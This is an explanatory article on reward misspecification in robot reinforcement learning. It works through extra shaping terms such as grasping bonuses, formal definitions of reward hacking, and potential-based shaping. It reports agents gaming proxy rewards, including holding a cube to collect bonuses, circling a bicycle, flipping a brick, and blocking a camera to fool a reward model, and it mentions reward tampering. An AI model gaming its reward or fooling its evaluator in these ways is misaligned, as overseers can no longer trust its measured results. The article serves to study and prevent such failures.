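# Reward misspecification from extra terms in hand-written reward functions

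## Rewards, goals and the terms designers add

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives at every step, calculated by a rule called the reward function. Somebody has to write that rule, and in robotics it is usually an engineer, who must express in code what the robot should achieve. Engineers usually add other terms to the goal itself. These terms give the agent reward for moving near an object, closing the gripper around it and lifting it, and subtract reward for collisions or wasted motion.

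Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what the reward function rewards and what its designer wants done. The extra terms designers add are one source of this mismatch, and they are easy to overlook because each looks sensible on its own.

### A robot arm and a cube

Suppose a robot arm has to lift a small cube off a table. At every step, the agent reads the *state* of the scene, which here consists of the positions and velocities of the arm's joints and the positions of the hand and cube. It then chooses an *action*. In ManiSkill2, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, an action for this kind of arm is a list of seven numbers between −1 and 1 that move and turn the hand and work the gripper. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, usually a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible actions. The simulator computes the action's effect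 on the scene, the reward function returns a number, and the cycle repeats. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the starting position to a time limit.

The agent does not try to make any single reward large. It tries to make the *return* large, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1, and small changes in it can greatly change how much later rewards are worth. In *TEXT2REWARD*, a study of reward code written by a language model, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained ManiSkill2 policies with a γ of 0.95 under one learning algorithm and 0.85 under another. A reward of 1 received fifty steps from now is worth about 0.08 at a γ of 0.95, but only 0.0003 at 0.85. Small rewards given at every step can still add up. With a γ of 0.95, a reward of 0.25 per step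 has a discounted total of almost 5 over an episode of 200 steps.

### Scoring a policy and training it

A benchmark uses a *success criterion*, a yes-or-no test coded separately from the reward, to determine whether a policy has done the task. ManiSkill's *Introduction to Task Building*, the tutorial for people adding tasks to the current version of the benchmark, has them write a success test and treats a detailed reward function as optional. In its example task, the robot pushes a cube into a circle on the table. The test compares the cube's horizontal distance from the centre of the circle with the circle's radius, and the result does not depend on how the cube got there.

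The same division holds in Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a single robot arm. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes rewards that guide the agent through reaching, grasping and moving an object. But researchers compare algorithms by mean success rate, so a policy can earn a good return and still have a success rate of zero.

The success test and the reward function differ, for example, in a task where the arm carries a cube to a point in space. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube*, success requires the cube to be within 2.5 centimetres of the target and the arm to be nearly still. The function that tests for success also checks whether the gripper is holding the cube, but success doesn't depend on the result. The reward function, however, adds 1 for every step in which the gripper is holding the cube and the task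 is unfinished.

### Why designers add terms

The obvious way to train an agent on the same measure used to score it is to reward it only when it meets the success criterion. This is called a *sparse reward*. ManiSkill can generate one automatically from the success test: 1 for success, −1 for failure where the task defines failure, and 0 otherwise.

An untrained policy moves more or less at random, and random motion almost never picks up a cube. If it did so once in ten thousand episodes, the other 9,999 would all return zero, and the learning algorithm could not use the reward to rank them. An episode in which the gripper closed a centimetre too early would count the same as one in which the arm never came near the cube.

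*Support2Sim* (Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two rewards for a simulated arm on four tasks, including placing a banana on a box and stacking one box on another. Only the reward changed between runs of the same task. The sparse reward gave 1 for success at the final step. The *dense reward*, which also rewards partial progress at each step, gave at most 1.2 during the approach, between 4 and 5 for a grasp, between 6 and 7 for carrying the object over the goal, and 10 for success, with deductions for disturbing other objects, for abrupt actions and for letting go from a height. After about three million steps, the policies trained on the sparse reward did not even reach the object from an ordinary starting position, even though 40% of training episodes began with the hand already above the object or holding it. The policies trained on the dense reward learned to reach the object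 in all four tasks and lifted the banana in 119 of 128 trials.

The arm never fully completed a task with either reward, although policies that imitated a scripted expert succeeded in 91% of trials, so the tasks were feasible. On this evidence, dense reward gets learning started but does not guarantee that the arm will learn to complete the task.

Sparse rewards also work better when the policy starts with some skill. *DenseReward* (2026) takes a robot policy already trained on demonstrations and fine-tunes it on a benchmark's success signal, with and without an added signal for progress. The added signal gave equal or better results, a much smaller effect than Chopra and colleagues found when training from scratch. The need for extra reward terms seems to depend a good deal on how often the agent already succeeds without them.

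Most hand-written rewards for robots come from the harder situation, and they tend to have the same ingredients. When Xie and colleagues asked a language model to write reward code, they told it that such code typically includes the distance between the gripper and the object, the difference between the object's current state and its goal state, a penalty on the robot's actions, and optional constraints on the object or the robot. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) built the rewards for their *Meta-World* benchmark from reaching, grasping and placing parts. One reason they gave was that existing algorithms had to be able to solve each task individually. A reward function can have more penalties than positive terms. In OmniGibson, a household-robot simulator, the ready-made *grasp_reward* adds reward for being close to an object and for holding it, and subtracts reward for large actions, moving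 the hand, rotating the hand and colliding with anything else.

Adding these terms is not careless. One kind, potential-based shaping, rewards the discounted change in a score assigned to each state and provably leaves the best policy unchanged. But most designers choose their terms by intuition and adjust them until training works, and a signal of progress can be wrong. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) warns that inaccurate estimates of progress can steer a policy into states that look successful but are not.

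### The Lift Cube reward, line by line

In the ManiSkill2 task Lift Cube, a robot arm must pick up a cube and raise it by 0.2 metres. Xie and colleagues print the short reward function that human experts wrote for this task.

The function starts from a reward of zero and first tests for success. The cube's centre must be at least 0.22 metres above the table (the goal height plus half the cube's width), and no joint of the arm may have a velocity above 0.2. If both conditions hold, the function returns 2.25 and skips the rest of its code.

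Otherwise it adds up three terms. The reaching term is 1 − tanh(5d), where d is the distance in metres between the gripper and the cube. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so the term is close to 0 when the gripper is far away and approaches 1 as it nears the cube. The term is steepest near the cube, so moving from 0.5 metres to 0.2 metres adds about 0.22, while the last 0.2 metres add 0.76. The grasping term is 0.25 whenever the simulator detects that the gripper is holding the cube. The lifting term is the cube's height above its resting position divided by the goal height, capped at 1, and it also applies only while the gripper holds the cube.

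The table shows the reward at five moments of a successful attempt, with the distance between gripper and cube counted as zero once the gripper has closed.

| Moment | Reaching | Grasping | Lifting | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand 0.5 m from the cube | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Hand 0.1 m from the cube | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Cube gripped, still on the table | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Cube gripped, 0.1 m up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
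| Cube 0.2 m up, arm still | – | – | – | 2.25 |

The reward for success, 2.25, is exactly the sum of the three terms' maximum values, so finishing the task brings no extra reward. An arm that holds the cube at full height but keeps shaking receives practically the same reward as one that has completed the task. The intermediate terms therefore provide nearly all the guidance.

The weights are a matter of judgement. In the expert code for Pick Cube, the older version of the carrying task, a grasp earns 1 instead of 0.25 and success earns 5. The Lift task in robosuite, another robot simulator, has the same maximum rewards as Lift Cube: 1 for reaching, 0.25 for grasping and 1 for lifting. The match is probably not a coincidence, which suggests that designers sometimes reuse existing weights instead of deriving their own.

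The reward function includes a term for grasping, although the success test doesn't require a grasp. Suppose the arm has balanced the cube on top of its closed fingers, 0.1 metres above the table and halfway to its goal, with the cube's centre 5 centimetres from the point the simulator uses as the gripper's position. The function detects no grasp, so it gives only the reaching reward, about 0.76. It gives a higher reward, 1.25, to an arm that grips the cube but leaves it on the table.

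The oddity hardly matters for Lift Cube, because a two-fingered gripper has no easier way to raise a cube than to grip it, and the written instruction is to pick the cube up. The same 0.25 for gripping would be harder to justify in a task where pushing is enough.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

Engineers can also train a *reward model* instead of writing the final reward function by hand. A reward model is a neural network that predicts a reward for each state. It is trained on *preference labels*, which record which of two states or clips is better. People find such comparisons easier than assigning a number to a state or demonstrating the task themselves.

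The link between labels and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If the reward model gives states A and B the rewards r(A) and r(B), the formula sets the probability that an annotator prefers A at

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

For clips instead of single states, the sum of the rewards over the clip takes the place of r.

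Suppose a half-trained model gives a reward of 1.5 to image A, which shows the cube in the air, and 0.5 to image B, which shows it on the table. The formula then gives a probability of 0.73 that the annotator prefers A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31 and the next update slightly widens the gap between the two rewards. At a gap of 3, the probability would be 0.95 and the loss 0.05. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31 and a larger update narrows the gap. The probability depends only on the gap, so rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 0.73. The labels therefore train the model to compare states but don't determine the zero point of its reward scale.

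A *vision-language model* (VLM), which takes images and text together and can judge how well an image meets a stated goal, can replace the human annotator. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4V are examples from 2023. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gave a VLM a one-sentence description of the goal and pairs of images from the agent's attempts. The VLM first compared the images in free text, then, in a second query, picked the better one or reported no difference. Wang and colleagues discarded the undecided pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. The agent trained using that model's rewards, and images from its new attempts were used to repeat the process.

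An existing reward function can also supply preference labels. A program computes the hand-written reward of both states and prefers the one with the higher reward. Wang and colleagues used these labels as a baseline, reasoning that labels from the benchmark's own reward should set an upper limit on performance. But the labels favor whatever the reward function favors, so with the Lift Cube code they would rank the gripped cube on the table above the balanced cube in the air. In one Meta-World task, Sweep Into, the policy trained on the VLM's labels outperformed the baseline, and Wang and colleagues suspected that a grasping term in the reward was the cause.

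A term that a designer adds to help an agent learn can reward something the task does not need. The agent may then learn to earn that reward while doing worse at the task, and the reward function will not flag this as an error.

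## What counts as an extra term, and what weak correlation means

Whether a reward term is extra depends on the task, so the term's code alone doesn't show it. The 0.25 reward for a grip suits Lift Cube, but the same line would be extra in a task where a push is enough.

### A test for extra terms

An extra term is a part of a hand-written reward function that rewards something the task does not require. A task can require an outcome because the designer wants it for its own sake, such as a cube in the right place. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, condense the advice of two standard textbooks into a rule: "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." A task can also require something that nobody wants for its own sake, because the task can't be completed without it. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2011), a paper on automated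 planning, calls this a *landmark*, a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that solves the task. A term is therefore extra if it rewards something that the designer doesn't want for its own sake and that isn't a landmark.

| What the term pays for | Task | Wanted in itself? | Landmark? | Extra? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the cube | Carry a cube to a point in the air | No | Yes | No |
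| Holding the cube | Sweep a cube into a hole | No | No | Yes |
| Gripping the handle | Pull out a drawer | No | No | Yes |
| Low effort | Any task where energy or wear matters | Yes | No | No |
| Low effort | Any task where the penalty only steadies training | No | No | Yes |

The landmark test is more useful if it covers only solutions that the robot has a realistic chance of learning. If it covered every possible solution, almost every grasping term would count as extra, because an arm could in principle carry a cube balanced on its closed fingers. Under the narrower test, whether a grasping term is extra depends on the gripper and the scene. For example, a grip is a landmark of carrying a cube through the air for a two-fingered gripper, but not for a scoop.

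A term can reward more of a necessary step than the task needs. Even a landmark has to be true only once, but a grasping term usually gives reward at every timestep while the hold lasts, so an arm that grips the cube and never moves it also collects this reward.

In Sweep Into, the robot can grip the cube and drag it to the hole, or push it there with closed fingers. Because pushing works, the grasping term is extra. A grasping term would also be extra in Open Drawer, another Meta-World task. Most people would probably think first of gripping the handle, but a finger hooked behind it can also pull the drawer out. An extra term is not necessarily harmful. In Open Drawer, it would steer the agent towards one good method over another, and a designer might accept that in return for faster learning.

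Effort penalties are harder to classify, because the answer depends on what the designer wants and a yes-or-no success test usually ignores effort. If two policies both succeed and the designer would give something up to get the one that uses less energy, the penalty expresses a real wish. Knox and colleagues discuss a similar case in driving, where a reward for saving fuel could discourage a car from accelerating out of the way of a collision. If the designer really cares about fuel and has weighted it correctly, the collision penalty will easily outweigh that reward. Trading one term against another can improve the overall result when both express real wishes, but not when one of them only hints at good behaviour.

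Published reward functions often mix hints about how to behave with the true reward. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that 13 included such hints, for example rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. They studied eight of the 13 closely, and none of those explicitly separated the hints from the true reward. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

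### Correlation with success

Wang and colleagues suspected the grasping term in Sweep Into because they considered it "not directly correlated to task success". A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities vary together. Here the quantities are whether the arm grasped the cube in an episode and whether the episode succeeded.

Suppose the arm grasps the cube in 50 of 100 episodes. It succeeds in 40 of those episodes and in 10 of the other 50.

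| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Grasped | a = 40 | b = 10 |
| Did not grasp | c = 10 | d = 40 |

For two yes-or-no quantities, the correlation is

(ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] = (1,600 − 100) / 2,500 = 0.6.

If 30 of the 50 grasping episodes succeed and 25 of the other 50 do, the same formula gives 0.10. This correlation is weak, so knowing whether the arm grasped the cube hardly helps to predict whether it succeeded.

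A weak correlation doesn't show that a term is extra. Suppose an arm has to carry a cube through the air, and in 100 episodes it grasps the cube 98 times, then completes the task in 49 of those episodes and drops the cube in the other 49. No episode succeeds without a grasp, yet the correlation between grasping and success is only 0.14, because nearly all the failures also include a grasp.

The correlation also depends on which policy generates the episodes. An untrained arm never grasps anything, and a scripted expert may grasp every time. In both cases the correlation is undefined, because the formula divides by zero when the outcome never varies. It can be computed only for a policy whose outcomes vary, such as a half-trained one. The correlation also depends on the unit being compared, which is a whole episode in the example above but a single image in the preference labels of the Sweep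 Into experiment. Those images came from the agent's own attempts, so the mix of behaviour behind the labels changed during training.

Training on a term is meant to change behaviour. Suppose that in the first example, where the correlation was 0.6, the agent learns to grasp in 95 of 100 episodes. The original 100 episodes fit two explanations equally well. One is that grasping made the episodes succeed. In that case, the success rates of 80% with a grasp and 20% without one should hold, and 77 episodes will succeed instead of 50. The other is that the grasping episodes did better only because an arm has to reach the cube before it can either grasp it or push it. In that case, the agent may learn to reach the cube, grip it and stay there. If 19 of the 95 grasping episodes and 4 of the other 5 then succeed, the success rate falls from 50% to 23% and the correlation falls from 0.6 to −0.31.

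The same ambiguity arises in reward models. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe an annotator who wants a robot to pick up a large box. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, so a reward model can fit all the labels by colour alone. It may then prefer a small red box to a large blue one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is what people really find acceptable, s is a feature that happened to be rewarded in the preference data, and α is the weight on q. It gives a small example in which training on r makes acceptable outputs rarer, even though r looked like a good predictor in the training data.

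In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt measured how such correlations change during training. They trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. For each flawed reward, they measured its correlation with the intended reward over 30 episodes from an agent less than 1% of the way through training, and over another 30 from the agent that scored highest on the flawed reward. The correlation was lower for the trained agent but usually still high. Even so, some agents did badly on the intended reward. The correlation was still informative at the extremes, where very high values coincided with no damage and the one negative value coincided with the most.

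### Hackable rewards

Researchers use the term *reward hacking* when an agent earns a high reward but does badly by the designer's standards. The *proxy reward* is the reward used in training, and the *true reward* is one that would express exactly what the designer wants.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks in the opposite order to the true reward:

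J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is a policy's expected return. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that pays only for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that pays only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

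This proxy leaves something out, but adding a term can have the same effect. Suppose one policy pushes the cube into the hole in 60% of episodes and never grips it, while another always grips it and succeeds in 50%. If the reward is 1 for success plus a single bonus of 0.25 for a grasp, the pushing policy averages 0.60 and the gripping policy averages 0.75, so the worse policy scores higher under the proxy.

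Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, hardly any proxy is unhackable. Except where a reward rates all policies equally, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does.

The reason is easiest to see for an agent that tosses a weighted coin at the start of each episode and then follows either the best policy or the worst one. Suppose a third policy is worth as much as a 30% chance of the best policy under the true reward, and as much as a 50% chance under the proxy. A coin with a 40% chance is then better than the third policy under the true reward and worse under the proxy. To avoid all such conflicts, the two percentages must agree for every policy, which means the two rewards rank all policies alike. A longer argument extends the result to policies that look only at the current state. The result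 still holds for sets containing only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. For a finite set of policies, however, some unhackable proxy always ranks the policies differently from the true reward without rating them all equal.

By this standard, almost any grasping term makes a reward hackable, in carrying as well as in sweeping, so we can't use the definition to separate extra terms from useful ones. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking in practice. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) add that we can't tell from hackability whether the policy an agent learns will be good or bad.

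### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions that a chosen *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, visits. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

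In their traffic simulation, the true reward is short commutes and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. The two are correlated among human-like drivers. But an agent that optimises average speed learns to stop a car on the slip road, so that motorway traffic never has to slow down for merging cars, while the cars behind the stopped one wait indefinitely. The median true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. A simpler test, in which a robot waters tomatoes, is closer to the case of an extra term, because the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The robot's true reward fell from 5.86 to 2.35.

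Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a limit on how badly a correlated proxy can mislead:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × D].

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in units of the reward's standard deviation under that policy. D measures how far the new policy's mix of states and actions has moved from the base policy's. The result holds only if the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does.

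The proof also shows that the proxy gain can never exceed D. With a correlation of 0.6, the formula guarantees a true improvement when the proxy gain is more than 80% of D. With a correlation of 0.10, the proxy gain would have to be more than 99.5% of D, so a weakly correlated proxy comes with practically no guarantee, though it won't necessarily do harm.

The result is hard to apply to a grasping term. It concerns the correlation of the whole reward, which can be high even if one term contributes nothing. It also requires a sensible base policy, and a robot that learns from scratch starts with random movements that almost never succeed. If the base policy is a randomly moving arm, a policy that sweeps cubes more reliably than that arm is not reward hacking by this definition, even if another policy sweeps them more reliably still. Marklund and colleagues object that the definition leaves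 the choice of base policy open and treats a policy slightly worse than the base policy the same as a disastrous one.

### Where a grasping term fits

Pan and colleagues sort misspecified rewards by the kind of mistake. In *misweighting*, the reward includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative weights. In an *ontological* error, it uses different considerations to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. In a *scope* error, it measures the right thing over too small an area, such as traffic on motorways but not on local streets.

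A grasping term in a sweeping task fits best in Pan and colleagues' ontological class, although it could also count as misweighting, since its correct weight is zero. They class a reward that ignores political cost altogether as ontological, along with the only one of their nine rewards that adds a new consideration. That reward is for *Riverraid*, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and scores points for destroying enemies. The true reward was the game score, while the proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible.

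The added penalty for shooting did not lower the score as the agents became more capable. Larger networks shot less but survived longer, and earned points for passing checkpoints. Some agents, though, found a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level, which earned them a high proxy reward. A clearly unnecessary term did little damage in this game, but one game is not enough to establish that added terms are usually safe.

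### Tampering and misgeneralised goals

An agent that grasps a cube for the bonus earns exactly what the code offers, without changing the reward function or corrupting the information that goes into it. An agent that does either is engaged in *reward tampering*, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyse in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists tampering and the optimisation of poorly correlated proxies as separate categories. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and consider the boundary imprecise. The imprecision is visible in one of their examples of hacking, in which a robot fooled the reward model by placing itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp.

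An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that do well in training and then competently pursue an unintended goal in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game agent rewarded only for collecting a coin. The agent instead learns to run to the end of the level, because reaching the end and collecting the coin were correlated during training.

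Comparing returns helps to tell this apart from a misspecified reward. If the agent runs past a coin that has moved, it earns nothing, so the reward function correctly scores this behaviour as a failure. If an arm earns a higher return for gripping a cube and never sweeping it than for a clean sweep, the reward function is misspecified. A lower return doesn't rule out the grasping term as the cause, though, because the term may have kept the agent from ever discovering the sweep.

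## When an added bonus changes which policy is best

The best policy under a reward function is the one with the highest expected return. If adding a bonus for grasping changes which policy is best, a better learning algorithm makes the problem worse, because the agent becomes better at the wrong behaviour. Whether a bonus changes the best policy depends at least as much on how often the agent can collect it as on its size.

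### Hold or finish

Suppose a robot arm has just gripped a cube. It can finish the task at once, which earns a single reward of 10 and ends the episode, or it can keep still and collect a grasping bonus of 0.25 at every step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, holding the cube forever is worth

0.25 + 0.25γ + 0.25γ² + … = 0.25 / (1 − γ) = 25.

The best policy is therefore never to finish. An arm that holds the cube for n steps and then finishes has a return of

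25(1 − γⁿ) + 10γⁿ = 25 − 15γⁿ,

which rises with every step of delay.

The answer reverses if the episode continues after success and the arm receives 2.25 at every step from then on. Success is then worth 2.25 / (1 − γ) = 225. An arm that finishes after n steps has a return of 25 + 200γⁿ, which falls with every step of delay.

| The arm finishes after | Return if success earns 10 once | Return if success earns 2.25 per step |
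|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 10 | 225 |
| 50 steps | 15.9 | 146 |
| 100 steps | 19.5 | 98 |
| Never | 25 | 25 |

In general, holding forever beats finishing at once if b / (1 − γ) is greater than S, where b is the bonus per step, γ is the discount factor and S is the single reward for success. With a γ of 0.95, one of the values Xie and colleagues used for ManiSkill2, holding forever is worth only 5, so the arm should finish and take the reward of 10. Holding forever becomes better when γ rises above 0.975. Because γ is usually a setting of the learning algorithm, an engineer who reads only the reward code can't tell which policy is best.

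Real episodes have a time limit. Over 200 steps at a γ of 0.99, holding the cube to the end returns about 21.7, still far more than 10. If the arm's input includes the time left, it can raise its return to about 23.0 by holding the cube for 199 steps and finishing on the last one. The bonus then wouldn't lower the success rate, but it would make the robot very slow. If the input doesn't include the time left, the arm can't time its finish this way, and its best policy is to hold the cube until the episode ends.

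### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add a bonus that never changes the best policy. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives the usual reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping gives each state a score, called its potential, and adds a bonus, F, based on the potentials of the states the agent moves between. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a much higher potential and loses when it moves back. The theorem is that a policy is best with F exactly when it is best without F, even if the potentials are inaccurate or make no sense.

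The proof adds up F over an episode and shows that nearly all of it cancels. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it out for an episode of any finite length, but three steps are enough to see the pattern. If the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

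The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). The second also contains γ²Φ(s₂), and the third −γ²Φ(s₂). These pairs cancel, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For an episode of N steps, the same cancellation gives

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because s₀ is set before it acts. The term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks towards zero as N grows if the episode never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded. Every policy's return from a given starting state then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the policies keep their order.

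The same shift occurs at every point in an episode. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) derives it from the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Shaping lowers the value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. A nearly optimal policy also stays exactly as close to optimal as it was.

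To put the grasping bonus in this form, let Φ be 0.25 when the arm is gripping the cube and 0 otherwise, with γ again at 0.99. Closing the gripper on the cube then adds 0.99 × 0.25 − 0 = 0.2475. Each further step of holding adds 0.99 × 0.25 − 0.25 = −0.0025, and letting go adds −0.25. If the arm holds the cube forever, the deductions for holding have a discounted total of −0.2475, which exactly cancels the gain from closing the gripper. Holding forever therefore earns a total of zero, so an arm that can finish for a reward of 10 should do so as soon as possible.

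Designers sometimes leave out the discount and add Φ(s′) − Φ(s), according to Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024). The terms then don't fully cancel when γ is below 1, and the remainder is equivalent to a bonus of (1 − γ)Φ at every step, starting from the first state the agent reaches. For the gripped cube, this bonus is 0.0025 per step, or 0.25 in total if the arm holds on forever, which is harmless next to a success reward of 10.

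### How an episode ends

The formula for a finite episode contains the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on where the episode stops and therefore on the agent's actions. Grześ gives an example in which this term changes the best policy. From one state, an agent can move to either of two final states. The first earns it nothing and the second earns it 100. A designer gives the first a potential of 1,000, the second a potential of 10, and the starting state a potential of 0. With a γ of 0.99, entering the first final state now earns 990 and entering the second earns 109.9, so the agent does best by choosing the state that originally earned nothing. The same reversal happens for any γ above about 0.1.

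The remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where an episode stops. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the final step, but that doesn't work, because a difference in potential between the states just before the end can have the same effect. The rule also covers episodes that run out of time. The potential is set to zero only for the episode that stops in that state, and the state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it.

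For the grasping potential, forgetting this rule would have little effect. An arm still holding the cube after 200 steps would keep 0.25 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.03. Forgetting it matters more when episodes are short or potentials are large compared with the reward for success.

According to Klassen, when there is no discounting (γ = 1), the theorem also requires every policy to eventually reach a final state that has zero potential and earns no further reward. Without such a state, returns could grow without limit, so comparing policies by their returns would no longer work.

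When the final potential is set to zero, the agent loses the potential of its previous state on the last step, so reaching the goal can give a negative reward if that potential was high. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) prevent this by keeping every potential below 0.9 in tasks where reaching the goal earns 1, so that the final step always has a positive reward. The theorem doesn't require this limit, but the limit gives an agent that is still learning an incentive to end the episode at the goal.

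### What the converse claims

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from rescaling the rewards, potential-based shaping is the only kind of change guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment. Other bonuses can still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular environment. For example, a bonus of 0.25 for every step of holding is not potential-based, yet finishing was still the best policy when γ was 0.95.

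Conversely, according to Parr's slides, any bonus that isn't potential-based changes the best policy in at least one environment. That environment may not be the one the designer is working on. A designer who knows the task well can check whether a per-step bonus is safe for it, but would have to check again after changing the discount factor, the time limit or the reward for success.

Parr explains the converse through loops. Without discounting, a bonus is safe only if it adds up to zero whenever the agent returns to a state it has already visited, because otherwise the agent can gain reward by repeating the loop. Suppose the arm receives a bonus of 0.25 each time it closes its gripper on the cube, with no deduction for opening it. An arm that could grip and release on alternate steps would collect the bonus every second step, which at a γ of 0.99 is worth about 12.6, again more than the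 10 for finishing. According to Grześ, researchers had found before the theorem existed that an agent could gain by repeatedly returning to an area with a positive reward if leaving carried no penalty.

Designers can still reward intermediate steps under the theorem. One of the experiments in Klassen's slides has an agent on a grid that must collect four flags in order and then go to a goal. The potential is

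Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5) / 5,

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of t, and the agent can't repeat the gain, because a collected flag stays collected. A robot designer could treat gripping a cube in the same way, except that a grip can be lost, in which case the arm would have to pay the gain back.

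The reward functions for Lift Cube in ManiSkill2, Lift in robosuite and grasping in OmniGibson all give the arm reward at every step it stays in a good position. Parr's statement to students that after the 1999 paper "everybody changed how they do shaping" is therefore too strong for robotics.

### Agents that kept collecting the bonus

The best-known loop comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, who trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but "did not punish it for ..." (quoted in Klassen). The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned the bonus on the half of each circle that approached the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

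Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal. Every move along the row gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward gives 2 and a move back gives −1. The agent therefore gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and by repeating this indefinitely it can collect more than any finite reward at the goal. If the designer instead gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the added term is still 3 for a move forward but −3 for a move back. A trip there and back then gives a total of −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

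In Parr's version of the bicycle task, a bonus for staying upright could cause similar trouble. Over a long ride, these bonuses can outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to keep going in circles. In Parr's other example, a robot footballer with a bonus for getting the ball may learn to vibrate against the ball, touching it again and again, and never try to score.

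In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. To encourage lifting, they rewarded the height of the bottom face of the brick being stacked. The arm turned the brick over, which raised that face without lifting the brick off the table. Flipping may not have been the best policy under this reward. If a completed stack would have earned more over the episode, the arm had learned a worse policy that was easier to find. If the height term had been a potential, flipping the brick would have earned nothing in the long run, though the arm might still have tried it first.

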